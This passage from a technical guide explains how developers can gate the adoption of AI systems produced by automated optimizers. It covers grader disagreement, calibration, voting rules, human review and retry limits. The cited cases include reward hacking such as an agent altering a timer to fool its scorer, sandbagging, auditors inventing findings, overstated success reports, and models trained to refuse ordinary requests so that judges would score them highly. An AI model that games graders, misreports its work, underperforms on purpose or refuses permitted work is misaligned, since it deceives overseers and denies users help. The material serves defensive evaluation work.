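Pooling every past system into one calibration set assumes that normal disagreement is about the same for all of them, but *BAITBENCH* suggests that it varies between systems. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of seven agents had cheated in about 180 runs of machine-learning tasks. The table shows how often the two judges agreed. The right-hand column covers only the classification task with no signal to learn.

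| Agent | All tasks | No-signal task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2% | 73.3% |

The judges disagreed on 12.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs and 2.2% of GPT-5.4's. These rates include runs with cheating, so they are not the rates for sound systems. But the amount of cheating does not explain the differences, because the judges agreed more often about Claude Opus 4.6, which cheated most, than about Gemini 3 Flash. On the no-signal task, much of the disagreement came from the judges tolerating different amounts of luck in a score. The GPT judge flagged 21.0% of those runs and the Claude judge 11.7%. On the other two tasks, the judges agreed on about 97% of runs.

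A gate that raised an alarm whenever these judges disagreed on more than 10% of a candidate's runs would mostly detect which agent was being judged. It would flag only Gemini 3 Flash. The judges' rate of disagreement on a new version of GPT-5.4 could triple to 6.6%, and that version would still pass.

A single threshold also spreads false alarms unevenly across types of work. Suppose half of all sound candidates do routine coding, where graders rarely disagree, and half do open-ended research, where they often do. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate overall might then flag 10% of the sound research systems and none of the sound coding ones. It would miss coding exploits that caused only moderate disagreement. Setting a separate threshold for each group would give both a 5% false-alarm rate.

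Separate thresholds need more data because each group needs its own reference systems. A team with 99 sound systems can guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate if it pools them. If it splits them into five groups of 19 or 20, it can guarantee only about 5% in each. Guaranteeing 1% in every group would take 495 sound systems, and testing 60 exploits per group would take 300.

One compromise is to subtract the group's average disagreement from each case's score, divide by the group's standard deviation, and pool the results. This needs only two estimates per group, but it assumes that the adjusted scores have the same distribution in every group. A team with few cases should separate only groups that clearly differ, and define them before it sees the new candidate's scores.

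Changing the threshold cannot make a detector better at telling exploits from honest runs. The four strongest detectors that Quan and colleagues tested did worse on long runs with tools, partly because they ranked exploits above honest runs less reliably. Their AUROC, which measures this ranking and does not depend on a threshold, was 7.7 to 12.2 points lower on those runs. Only better evidence or better graders can improve the ranking.

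### When an optimizer chooses the new cases

All these guarantees assume that a new candidate resembles the calibration cases, though ordinary differences between them may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met its target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. However, the test did not include chatbots that had been optimized against the judges.

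Selection can break the assumption even for sound candidates. Suppose a team uses sound systems that no search selected to set a limit on the signed gap, and each of these systems has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. An optimizer then makes 16 equally good candidates and submits the one with the highest score. If only the optimized metric is noisy, the winner exceeds the limit whenever any of the 16 does, which happens 56% of the time. If the held-out graders are equally noisy, the winner still exceeds it about 30% of the time. The sound systems in the calibration set should therefore be winners of similar searches, and the team will need new calibration systems when the search changes.

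*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies the same difficulty in protein design. An engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to choose a new protein with a high predicted quality. Because the model helped choose the new protein, its errors on the measured proteins are a poor guide to its error on the new one. The paper's correction gives more weight to measured proteins that the selection process would likely have proposed. This requires the probability of each proposal, which nobody knows when a language model is rewriting prompts. The correction also works only if the process that sampled the original cases could have produced the new one.

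An exploit that nobody has seen before fails that last condition. The limit of 4.9% after 60 successes applies only to exploits like those 60, mixed in the same proportions. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test cases to real ones, a perfect test result places no limit on the failure rate in use.

A team can roughly estimate how badly its threshold would do on new types of exploit by leaving out one type at a time, setting the threshold on the rest, and measuring how many of the omitted exploits the gate catches. Quan and colleagues tested trained detectors similarly, leaving out one data source at a time. Training improved detection on five of the six omitted sources, so what a detector learns from known exploits often but not always carries over to new material.

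## Adopt, escalate or block: the rule and the human review

After calibration, developers know roughly how often each grader flags a sound candidate and how often it catches an exploit. They still need a rule for using the graders' verdicts to adopt, escalate or block a candidate, and a procedure for human review of escalated candidates.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three graders each independently flag 10% of sound candidates. The table shows how four voting rules perform against two kinds of exploit. In the third column, each grader independently catches 80% of exploits. In the last column, only one grader has the evidence needed to detect a given exploit, and each grader has it for a third of the exploits. The grader with the evidence catches the exploit 80% of the time, while the other two flag it no more often than they flag sound candidates.

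| The gate stops a candidate if | Sound candidates stopped | Exploits missed, if all graders can see them | Exploits missed, if only one grader can see each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three graders flag it | 0.1% | 48.8% | 99.2% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 10.4% | 84.6% |
| One named grader flags it, or both others do | 10.9% | 7.2% | 61.8% |
| Any grader flags it | 27.1% | 0.8% | 16.2% |

A majority vote works well when the graders have the same evidence and differ mainly through noise, but it works badly when their evidence differs, because the others will usually outvote the only grader that can detect an exploit. Requiring unanimous approval misses far fewer exploits but stops more than a quarter of sound candidates. Both effects are weaker when the graders' errors are correlated, and no rule catches an exploit that every grader accepts.

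Developers can combine the rules. Three AI judges that answer the same question vote, and their majority counts as one verdict, while hidden tests and mechanical checks keep separate vetoes. If the judges' majority wrongly flags 2.8% of sound candidates and two mechanical checks wrongly flag 1% each, the gate stops about 4.7% of sound candidates. The gate can block a stopped candidate if a very reliable check flagged it, and otherwise escalate it to human review.

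Averaging the scores is riskier, because a large gain on one grader can hide losses on others. Candidate A in the earlier example gained 2.0 units on the optimized metric, but its average gain on three held-out graders was zero. Its average gain across all four graders was 0.5, so a gate that required an average gain of 0.3 would adopt it. Averaging is appropriate when all the graders measure the same quality and their errors are independent.

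### Different error limits for success metrics and guardrails

Technology companies face a similar problem in A/B tests, which assign users at random to the current product or a changed version and compare the results on several metrics. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that Spotify uses. It applies to whole product versions, so it is closer to an adoption gate than tests on single outputs are. Spotify's rule recommends releasing a change only if all four of these conditions hold:

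- At least one *success metric*, which the change is meant to raise, improves significantly.
- Every *guardrail metric*, which the change must not harm, passes a test that rules out a fall larger than a chosen margin.
- No metric gets significantly worse.
- No check on the experiment itself fails. One such check confirms that users were split between the versions in the planned proportions.

Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections for chance. With several success metrics, a useless change has several chances to succeed by luck. If five independent metrics each have a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one will appear to improve. Dividing the 5% by the number of success metrics corrects for this. Guardrails don't need this correction because a change must pass all of them, so adding more doesn't make it more likely to succeed by luck.

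Each added guardrail gives a good change another chance to fail. If each of ten independent guardrails passes a harmless change 80% of the time, all ten pass it only 10.7% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable chance of losing a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. With ten guardrails and a 20% limit, each test must pass a harmless change 98.2% of the time.

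That takes more data. Suppose a guardrail metric is a pass rate of about 70%, the margin is 3 points, and the two systems answer separate samples. The standard formula then gives about 2,900 items per system for an 80% chance of passing the guardrail, and about 6,500 for a 98.2% chance. Running both systems on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed.

Schultzberg and colleagues simulated tests with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. The table shows how often the rule released a change when all the metrics were independent. The usual correction divides the false-positive limit among all the tests.

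| Correction | Good changes released | Useless changes released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 4.7% |
| Usual correction | 32.3% | 1.6% |
| Separate corrections by type of metric | 85.9% | 4.2% |

Without any correction, adoption of useless changes stayed below 5% only because false alarms from the guardrails and other checks stopped most of the useless changes that had scored well by chance. These false alarms also stopped most of the good changes.

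An adoption gate can use this rule with one change. The success metric should be a held-out grader rather than the optimized metric, because the search has already selected the candidate for a high score on the optimized metric. The corrections also account only for chance, so they don't protect against an exploit that reliably raises a score.

A strict rule rejects most proposals. Spotify's *Confidence blog* reports that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect a regression, and Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% lead to a released improvement. Neither figure measures how many of the rejected changes were sound. *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using AI judges before an experiment to choose which changes are worth testing.

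### Why a mechanical rejection overrides an AI judge

Wahi's pipeline applies a proposed prompt change only if the change passes the mechanical checks and an AI judge approves it, so the judge can't override a failed check. The pipeline then keeps the change only if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before.

The reason for this order is that the judge reads text that another model wrote to win its approval, and persuasive wording may sway the judge but cannot change a count of edits. The judge also cannot tell from the text alone how the changed prompt will behave.

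Six of the 13 rejections and reversions listed earlier were changes that lowered a pass rate, and all six had passed the mechanical checks and the judge's review. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Measuring the changed system stopped more bad changes than any single check of the text did. But in a run on 100 cases, this evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, drafting a change and judging it used about 15,000 in total. Running the mechanical checks first makes sense because they take almost no compute.

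The 13 events may not all have been successes, because most suites had fewer than 20 cases and repeating an unchanged evaluation could move the result by one case. A rule that reverses every change followed by a lower result will therefore reverse some harmless changes. The two rejections for too many examples occurred because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per change, while the check, in a separate file, allowed only one.

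### When a faulty check has a veto

The harm from a wrong veto depends on whether the optimizer can try again. In Wahi's loop, the optimizer receives the reason for a rejection and can revise the change up to three times before the pipeline restores the last good prompt, so a wrong veto usually adds just one retry. A wrong veto at an adoption gate can discard the whole improvement.

A faulty check does most harm when it rejects the same correct behaviour every time. One of Wahi's metrics compared the contract text that an agent quoted with the text that a human reviewer had marked. It divided the number of distinct words the two passages shared by the number that appeared in either, and required a result of at least 0.50. If the reviewer marked 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the result would be 0.45 and the agent would fail. If this metric could veto adoption,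 it would reject every candidate that quotes concisely and favour those that copy boilerplate. A check based on the corrupted tax labels described earlier would likewise reject any candidate that correctly reported missing tax clauses.

Developers should therefore measure a check's false-alarm rate before letting it block candidates. Ten independent checks that each wrongly reject 2% of sound candidates would together reject 18.3% of them. With the earlier example's costs and a 5% base rate, blocking without a review is worthwhile only if the share of exploits a check flags is at least 11.9 times the share of sound candidates it flags. A check that catches 30% of exploits should therefore block only if it flags at most 2.5% of sound candidates, and otherwise escalate.

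When a check crashes, the gate should record that it produced no verdict. Wahi's pipeline twice turned a technical failure into a score. Unreadable ratings became 3s, which helped a broken prompt, and a crash on a list of correct answers could produce a pass rate of 0%. Spotify avoids this error by treating a result as ready for a decision only if the setup and data collection worked (*Beyond Winning*).

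When a reviewer finds that a veto was wrong, the team should fix the check that caused it and rerun that check on both the candidate and the incumbent. Waiving the check for one candidate would leave the fault in place for the next.

### How GPT-4o's metrics overruled its testers

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when there is no rule for handling conflicts between graders. OpenAI describes four kinds of evaluation that it runs before a launch. Offline tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, chat performance, and personality. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Internal experts talk to the model, and a small share of users try it in an A/B test.

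The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about tone and style. They did not explicitly report sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users), and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' comments, but decided to launch it.

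OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Each part of the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought the combination may have caused the problem. This is a good reason to run the gate on the finished candidate even if every component has already passed.

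OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would be able to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Expert testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give feedback.
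- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and explain known limitations even for small updates.

The case shows that experts can notice a real problem before they can name it, and that several favourable metrics can all miss it. It does not show how reliable such unease is, because the account does not include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. If testers doubted every one, their doubts about this update were not evidence of a problem.

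Instead of launching or cancelling the update, the company could also have delayed it for a few days to check the testers' impression, for example by comparing how the old and new versions replied to users with reckless plans. Even weak evidence justifies such a delay when missing a problem would do far more harm than holding a review.

### What the reviewer should see

The reviewer's task is to find out why the graders disagree. The quickest place to start is often the list of differences between the candidate and the incumbent. Anyone who compared Wahi's two prompts would have seen at once that the rubric was gone. The reviewer also needs the tasks, both systems' outputs and the full record of their actions. Removing the systems' names from the outputs keeps the reviewer from favouring the new version.

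The record of actions matters because an agent's final report may leave out how the agent got its result. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests AI monitors with only the task and final report, and again with the complete log. The monitors do not see the official result, and their prompt marks everything the agent wrote as untrusted. Human reviewers can likewise record a first judgement before they see the graders' verdicts. Afterwards, they will need the scoring record to find out whether a suspicious action changed the score.

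An AI summary is a poor substitute for the log. METR describes an agent that was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock, so that the scorer recorded a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and credited it with "valid algorithmic optimizations". In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of AI agents, METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing (quoted in Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

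A first review could reasonably cover the 20 outputs with the largest signed gaps and 20 chosen at random, each shown beside the incumbent's output on the same task. If an exploit affects 10% of outputs, the random 20 have an 88% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 2%, the chance is only 33%, so the outputs with large gaps are more useful for finding rare exploits.

Developers should also slip in some outputs they already know to be sound and some that contain known exploits. The results give the reviewer's error rates, which are needed for the cost thresholds. The sound outputs matter because a reviewer rewarded for finding problems may report false ones. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that AI auditors trained under two simple reward schemes learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not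 established. Even with a better scheme, false positives stayed low only when the training included harmless models.

### Reaching a decision

The reviewer's finding determines who should decide and what happens to the candidate.

| Finding | Evidence | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader | Its verdict changes after a repair | The grader's maintainer | Repair it and score both systems again |
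| Exploit | A specific action raised the score, and the gain disappears without it | The reviewer | Block the candidate and close the loophole |
| Trade-off | The gain is real, but another quality fell | The product's owner | Adopt or reject, and record the reason |
| Ambiguous task | Informed people still differ after seeing the same evidence | The rubric's owner | Clarify the task and score again |
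| Unclear cause | Logs or other evidence are missing | The reviewer | Keep the candidate suspended and collect the evidence |

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on a model for agent work, uses a similar standard for exploits in single runs. Its auditors confirm a case only when they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Ordinary errors and unfinished work do not count. Cases with missing evidence are marked unknown and go to a person. The report attributes most of the exploits it found to defects in the tasks and scoring systems, so blocking one candidate is not enough when the next can use the same defect.

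Failed attempts to cheat should be recorded separately from successful ones. METR labels a run as reward hacking if the model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. A failed attempt shows that the candidate may cheat when an easier opportunity appears, which the product's owner should know before adopting it. It does not prove that the candidate's gain is false, because a failed attempt cannot explain a higher score.

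The person who runs the optimizer should explain the candidate but should not make the final decision alone, because rejecting it means discarding their own work. The reviewer needs the authority to stop a launch. GPT-4o was launched even though its testers had raised doubts.

### How many alarms people can review

Most evidence on reviewers' workload comes from monitors that check single agent runs. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during a model evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

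In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported higher detection rates, about 98% for reward hacking and 71 to 81% for sandbagging, but also 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The article covers a pilot that Hall and Thompson posted on October 15, 2026, which repeated METR's tests on the MALT transcripts with GPT-5 and several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The 98% figure is less precise than it looks because MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking.

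The number of false alarms per catch depends on how common reward hacking is, as well as on the auditor. An auditor with 98% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise three false alarms for every two catches if about 3.3% of runs involved reward hacking. In ordinary use the share may be lower. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of overstated success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and evasion of monitoring at a similar rate. If 2% of 8,600 runs involved reward hacking, the same auditor would catch about 169 of the 172 and wrongly flag about 421 honest runs. At ten minutes per flag, checking all 590 would take about 98 hours.

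A gate can work with far less reading, because it requires an estimate of how common exploits are in the candidate's work, not a search for every one. Hall and Thompson similarly judge current auditors unsuitable where people must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for measuring how often misbehaviour occurs.

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate produce 500 outputs each, and an auditor flags 25 of the incumbent's and 60 of the candidate's. A reviewer reads a random 20 of the candidate's 60 flagged outputs and confirms 12 exploits. The estimate for all 60 is then 36 exploits, with a 95% range of about 22 to 49. If the candidate leads by 3 points, or 15 outputs, the reviewer can conclude that exploits could account for the whole lead without reading the other 40 flagged outputs.

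Reviews can still pile up. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the alarm fires on 13.5% of candidates. An optimizer that sends 50 candidates a week to the gate would create almost seven reviews, but a single reviewer who spends a day on each could finish only five. The team can apply the gate only to the winners of each search, run quick mechanical checks first or add a reviewer. Asking the reviewer to hurry would shorten the queue but probably let more exploits through.

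If no reviewer responds by the deadline, the incumbent should stay in use. In the same example, the probability of an exploit after an alarm is about 0.30. The expected loss is 30 units from adopting the candidate without a review and 7 units from rejecting it. The developers can later resubmit a candidate whose review expired, but the gate should compare it with whatever system is in use at that time.

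Keeping the incumbent by default may be wrong when it is causing harm, for example through a security flaw that the candidate fixes. The team should decide in advance who can approve an emergency release, limit that release to a small share of users at first, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

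## Keeping the gate useful when the optimizer learns from it

Most optimizers respond to a rejection by revising the candidate and resubmitting it until every grader at the gate accepts it. The revision may have removed the exploit, or it may have replaced an exploit that one grader detects with one that they all accept. After enough rounds, the search is optimizing for passing the gate as well as for the optimized metric, even if the only feedback is whether each candidate passed.

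### What repeated attempts do to a gate

Each time an exploit is resubmitted, it gets another chance to pass, just as it would if several versions were submitted in a batch. If each of five versions has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

This changes how strongly a pass indicates that a candidate is sound. In the earlier cost example, 5% of candidates relied on an exploit, and the alarm stayed silent for 20% of those and 90% of the sound ones. The table shows the effect of giving every candidate another attempt after an alarm.

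| Attempts allowed | Sound candidates that pass | Exploits that pass | Share of passing candidates that rely on an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.5% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 3.4% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 4.5% |

After a few retries, nearly all the sound candidates that set off a false alarm have passed, and further retries help only the exploits. In that example, a review was worthwhile above 2.8%, so a pass no longer justifies adoption with four or more attempts.

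The table assumes that the optimizer learns nothing from a rejection. If its chance of success rises from 20% to 30% and then 40% as it learns what the graders object to, at least one of three attempts succeeds 66% of the time, about as likely as a success in five attempts at a constant 20%. Retrying helps much less if the graders recognize the exploit however it is disguised.

The gate stays equally reliable when the optimizer discards each failed candidate and draws a new one from the same source. The share of exploits among passing candidates stays at 1.2%, however many candidates it draws. The AI Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument with a test that is right 90% of the time and a source that produces good systems 10% of the time. If developers discard failures and draw again, half of the systems that pass are good. If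 they instead train each system until it passes, the share of good systems stays near 10%, assuming that a small change can get a bad system through. Real searches fall between these two cases, because developers use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one.

### Models trained against a reasoning judge

A search can also find exploits that work on judges it never used. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained whole models against one AI judge and then scored them with another.

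The held-out judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly, while the reasoning judges first wrote out reasoning, which they had learned to imitate from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then trained three small language models for up to 1,200 steps to raise one small judge's scores. Afterward, gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

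When the training judge scored directly, its scores climbed towards the maximum while those from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. A gate that measured the signed gap between the two scores would have stopped these models. When the training judge was a sufficiently thorough reasoning judge, both scores rose, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these models, built from Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same exploit throughout. The model refused ordinary requests and added text that made the refusal look correct.

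The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark that uses different requests and has GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers. The table gives each model's score in percent, based on how often it beat a baseline.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a reasoning judge that compares answers | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against a reasoning judge that scores answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
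| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

Good agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers did not predict whether a judge would produce models that fooled gpt-oss-120b. On a standard index where 100 is perfect agreement, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, but only the reasoning judge produced such models. Rewriting the judge's prompt to describe the exploit did not help.

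A judge may not be independent even if the optimizer never sees its scores. In this study, the training judge had learned to imitate the reasoning of the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers left that step out, the trained models no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. Developers should not let a held-out judge label data or write rubrics for the graders used in the search. This precaution has limits, because the exploit also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

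Liu and colleagues suggest using ensembles of judges and regularly changing prompts and rubrics. But an ensemble of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably have approved the Llama models. Comparing the number of refusals with the incumbent's would have exposed the model that refused everything. The hidden part of a panel therefore needs at least one grader that is not an AI judge.

The transfer was uneven. Models built from Qwen did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard. Training also provided the search with more than a million scored answers. A gate returns one verdict per candidate, so it would reveal its weaknesses more slowly.

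### Disagreement as a penalty inside the search

An alarm uses disagreement after the search has finished. Developers can instead build it into the objective, so that the optimizer avoids candidates on which the graders differ. A simple version is

adjusted score = average score − *λ* × variance across graders,

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Candidate A in the earlier example had an average gain of 0.5 and a variance of 0.785. If *λ* is 0.5, its adjusted score is 0.11, and it loses to a candidate that every grader scores at 0.3. A stricter version uses only the lowest grader's score, which is −0.3 for candidate A.

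*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on language models. The researchers trained five small reward models on preferences with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped, and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. In one test, they used the objective to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Both penalties avoided over-optimization, but a plain average did not. The ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. When the researchers instead trained the language models on the objective, the penalties reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The main reward models had 44 million parameters, so the figures are dated.

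A later method discounts the reward by dividing it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents to cross a grid to a goal worth 10 points, past trap squares that paid 4 points but harmed the true objective. With the settings used, the agent chose actions by

adjusted value = estimated value / (1 + *m* + *h*),

where *m* is the standard deviation of the agent's own five value estimates and *h* is that of three simulated annotators' ratings. If both are 1, an action with an estimated value of 4 counts as only 1.3.

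On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, visits to traps fell 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274 over the last 100 runs. Tests on a smaller grid separated the effects of the method's parts. An ordinary agent visited traps 16.2 times, an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them visited 13.5 times, one that discounted using only its own estimates visited 4 times, and one using the full method never did.

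These results make the method look better than it is, because Singha made one simulated annotator much noisier on the traps than elsewhere, so the annotators were set up to disagree about the exploit. The full method's average true return on the smaller grid was still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for the ordinary agent, which means that it learned to avoid traps better than it learned the task. Training also took two to three times as much compute. The experiments evaluated whole agents, but very simple ones.

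A penalty can stop the search from producing exploits. An alarm only rejects them afterwards, which wastes weeks of work if each candidate takes that long to train. A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that using a test in training can raise the share of good systems by more than it weakens the test. In the cost example, suppose a penalty makes the alarm useless, so that exploits are just as likely as sound candidates to trigger it. The share of exploits among candidates that don't trigger it then equals the base rate, so the penalty leaves the team better off only if it cuts that rate from 5% to below 1.2%.

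Penalizing the optimizer for disagreement among the graders can leave the team unable to tell whether it has stopped exploiting them. The optimizer can keep the graders in agreement either by avoiding exploits or by finding ones that fool all of them. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, variance among noisy reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the optimizer was trained on their plain average, but only about 20% under the penalty. A gate that monitored variance would have had a clear signal in the first case and almost none in the second. True quality was also better under the penalty, so the low variance there largely reflected a real improvement, but variance would also have stayed low if the optimizer had learned to exploit an error that all the reward models shared.

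Developers can use disagreement as both a penalty during the search and an alarm at the gate if they assign each job to a separate group of graders and give the second group different evidence. The penalty then removes disagreement within the first group, but the gap between the two groups remains informative. This requires more graders, and exploits that work on one group can also work on the other, as the reasoning-judge study shows.

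### What to tell the optimizer after a rejection

Wahi's pipeline tells the optimizer why each change was rejected. It applies a separate cap of three attempts to each type of failure, namely failed mechanical checks, rejections by the AI judge and falls in the measured pass rate. The optimizer keeps its conversation between retries, so by the third attempt it has read every objection to its earlier drafts. This makes repairs efficient but also teaches the optimizer what this judge will accept. Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third try may only be "better targeted at the Teacher", the pipeline's name for the judge.

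How much detail the optimizer can safely be given about a rejection depends on the check. If a change contains three examples when the limit is one, the only useful response to that message is to remove two. Withholding such rules wastes attempts, as happened when the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the check did. Naming a forbidden phrase is riskier because the optimizer may simply paraphrase it. A judge's written objections are the riskiest to share because the optimizer can use them to tailor changes to the judge's preferences. A reasonable compromise is to give full reasons for exact rules, a broad category for a judge's rejection, and only the decision for held-out graders. With less detail, some sound candidates with a small fault will never get the repair they needed.

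A cap on attempts must also cover the whole search. Wahi starts each iteration with an optimizer that has no memory of earlier iterations, which limits learning but resets the count. With three attempts in each of five iterations, an exploit that has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 96% chance of passing at least once. Developers should count attempts across all descendants of a rejected candidate and require human review when the total reaches the limit.

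Withholding scores is an older idea. *The Ladder* (2015) describes a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so competitors learn nothing about the test data from small variations in score.

Even yes-or-no decisions leak information about the test set, because twenty of them can form about a million different sequences. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this leakage in a rule for adopting whole systems. Its method, REUSE, returns only which candidate it adopted, if any, so the test set can influence later candidates only through the history of decisions. REUSE counts the possible histories and divides one error limit among all the comparisons they could lead to. This keeps the chance of any false adoption in the whole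 search within that limit.

The evidence required to adopt a candidate grows quickly. In one example, the limit is 5%, half of it is reserved for estimating the size of the gains, and each round has eight candidates. In the first round, a candidate that never fails where the incumbent succeeds must also succeed on at least 11 tasks that the incumbent fails. By the tenth round, after two adoptions, that number rises to 30. In 200-round searches for a better classification program, false adoptions fell from as many as 20.7% of adoptions under other methods to none, and final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The guarantee covers overfitting to a fixed set of items, but an exploit that raises the grader's score on every task of that kind would count as a genuine improvement.

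### Fresh items, rotated graders and a final grader

Reusing one test set makes false gains accumulate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small agents that revised their own prompts and kept any revision that scored higher on the same 40 items. On a separate pool of 120 items that never influenced a decision, 30 to 42% of the accepted changes were no improvement, even though each run included one large real gain. When no real gain was available, 72 to 100% of the accepted changes were no improvement.

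Fresh items every round would prevent the optimizer from fitting the old ones, but few teams have a steady supply of labelled cases. A larger set only delays the problem. ZayxShawn kept the old items and required more evidence. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half the current total on the candidate at each item where it and the incumbent differ. A win for the candidate multiplies the total by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the change is adopted only if the total reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins. False adoptions fell to about zero. When the real gain was smaller, the test captured 14 points of it, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The threshold limits the chance of a false adoption to 5% for each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates could still produce five false adoptions.

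Scarce new test items are most useful when saved for the final decision, because the optimizer has had no chance to fit them. They don't protect against a biased judge.

Rotating graders can make such a bias harder to exploit, but rotating them with every submission gives an exploit repeated chances to pass. Suppose a gate picks one of four judges at random for each submission, and an exploit fools only one of them. The exploit has a 25% chance of passing on each attempt and a 76% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Changing judges only between searches avoids this, but each new judge needs its own calibration, and scores from different searches are no longer directly comparable.

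The grader most worth protecting is one that developers use only for final decisions. It scores the winner of a search once, after every other check, and its verdict never goes back to the optimizer. Developers can still leak the verdict if they change the search because this grader rejected the last winner, since the next search is then partly optimized for it. After a few such rejections, they should move the grader to the ordinary panel and find a new one for final decisions. An expert review or a carefully built test suite is hard to replace, so developers should reserve it for candidates they are otherwise ready to adopt.

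### When to recalibrate

A threshold is valid only for the graders, optimizer and tasks that produced it. Any of the following changes should trigger a new calibration.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A judge has a new model, prompt or rubric | Score the calibration systems again and reset the threshold |
| The optimizer has a new model, more attempts or more feedback | Collect sound winners from the new search and estimate the base rate again |
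| A new system becomes the incumbent | Recompute the common scale and the incumbent's scores |
| The candidate will do new kinds of work | Add labelled systems that do this work |
| An exploit gets past the gate | Add variants of it to the known exploits and recheck recent adoptions |

Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. Scoring the same fixed set of outputs every week will usually reveal this.

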